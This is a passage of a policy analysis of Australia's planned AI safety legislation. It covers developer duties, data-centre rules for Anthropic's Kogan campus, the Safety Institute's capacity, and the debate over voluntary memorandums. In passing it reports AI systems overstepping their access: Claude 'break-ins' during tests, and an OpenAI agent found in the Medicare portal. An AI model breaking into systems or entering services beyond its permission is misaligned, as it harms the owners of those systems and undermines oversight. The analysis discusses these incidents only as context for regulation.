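A duty to allow independent evaluation is narrower than a joint evaluation, because a developer could comply by giving evaluators access and answering their questions without explaining what it already suspects about the model's weaknesses. Evaluators learn more when the company's own researchers help them willingly, which is hard to require by law. The memorandum could therefore remain useful for safety work after the bill passes.

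Anthropic's planned campus at Kogan is a harder case for the data centre rules. Even the smaller version, at 1.44 gigawatts, is 48 times the proposed threshold, but Anthropic is only a tenant there. The law firm White & Case says in *Australian AI Update* (2026) that the division of obligations between developers and their large tenants needs closer analysis. If the duties fall only on the operator, Anthropic's promise to follow the Expectations will still matter. It is also unclear whether the standards would apply to a project that a council had approved before they became law, and Kogan could receive such approval early in 2027.

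None of the announced rules in the table would give Australian agencies or businesses access to frontier models. Merchant proposes using the standards to secure that access, by requiring American companies to promise Australia access to their running models as a condition of building data centres in Australia. That could give Australia a firmer claim than a memorandum would, although an American export order could still override it.

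### What the Safety Institute would do

The new regulator would work with the Safety Institute, which would independently assess models but leave penalties to the regulator. Under this division, companies may speak more openly to the institute's technical staff, who cannot fine them. They will be less open if they expect the institute to pass on everything they say, so the bill or a separate agreement should specify what it must share with the regulator.

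Capacity is the more immediate problem, because the institute has a small budget and the law could require it to assess new models from every major developer. In the rapid review, the institute was asked to consider what capacity it needs for technical research and evaluation, which suggests that the government did not yet know. Merchant would have it concentrate on national security evaluations. This is sensible with the current budget, but a legal duty to evaluate models more broadly would require more money or outside testers. White describes the planned tests as "third-party" evaluations, which could include tests by private firms.

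### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic does not appear to have published a detailed response to the November duties. Its earlier conduct suggests that it could accept most of them. It has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, let government bodies test many of its models, and disclosed break-ins by Claude during tests. Amodei's remarks in Canberra also make it awkward for the company to oppose regulation in principle. But supporting regulation in general is easier than accepting a particular deadline or penalty, and any submission Anthropic makes on the bill will be better evidence of its position.

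The duties would also apply to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic may welcome this, because a company that pays for careful testing is at a disadvantage if others can skip it. The law would also partly answer Toby Walsh's criticism, made on the day of the signing, that safe models from one company were not enough. Covering other companies through further memorandums would have been slow. The department has signed one with Microsoft, but OpenAI, whose agent was in the Medicare portal, made its August agreement with South Australia.

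### Did voluntary cooperation prepare the ground for the law or delay it?

Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that the Expectations led directly to the standards. The government published what it wanted in March, found out how companies and states responded, and announced in July that it would make much of it law. Anthropic's endorsement in clause 3.3 may have helped by showing that a leading developer could accept the terms. The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* reports that the government had also planned for the Safety Institute to find out where more regulation was needed, and quotes Charlton saying that the institute would help identify future risks.

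The evidence is weaker for safety. Incident reporting and model evaluation were on the agenda for the one-hour meeting with Anthropic, and both are now among the six duties. But these are standard topics in AI regulation, and officials could have copied all six duties from other countries. No published document shows that they learned anything from Anthropic that changed the proposals.

Critics can reply that the government proposed mandatory guardrails in September 2024 and will not have a bill before early 2027. In the meantime, OpenAI had no specific legal duty to tell Australia promptly what its agent had done. Announcements like the one in April may also have made the voluntary approach look more effective than it was, reducing the pressure for a law.

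But most of that delay came before the memorandum. The government dropped the guardrails four months before the signing and announced mandatory standards 105 days after it. The guardrails might not have covered the Medicare incident either, because the government had designed them for high-risk settings and the agent was an internal experiment overseas. The decision to rely on existing laws delayed regulation, and the memorandum resulted from that decision more than it caused the delay.

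*Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's publication The Strategist, offers a third explanation of why companies cooperate. It argues that AI companies with a substantial presence in Australia would have stronger incentives to engage with the Safety Institute. If so, a data centre may encourage cooperation more than either a memorandum or a law. But a government that depends on a company's investment may also hesitate to penalise it. Albanese seemed aware of this trade-off when he said that trying to legislate for every possible risk could cost Australia investment.

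The government could improve incident reporting without waiting for Parliament. It could ask Anthropic, OpenAI and the other developers to start following the fourth duty voluntarily now, with a fixed deadline and a contact available at any hour. If a company refused, ministers would know while they were still writing the bill.
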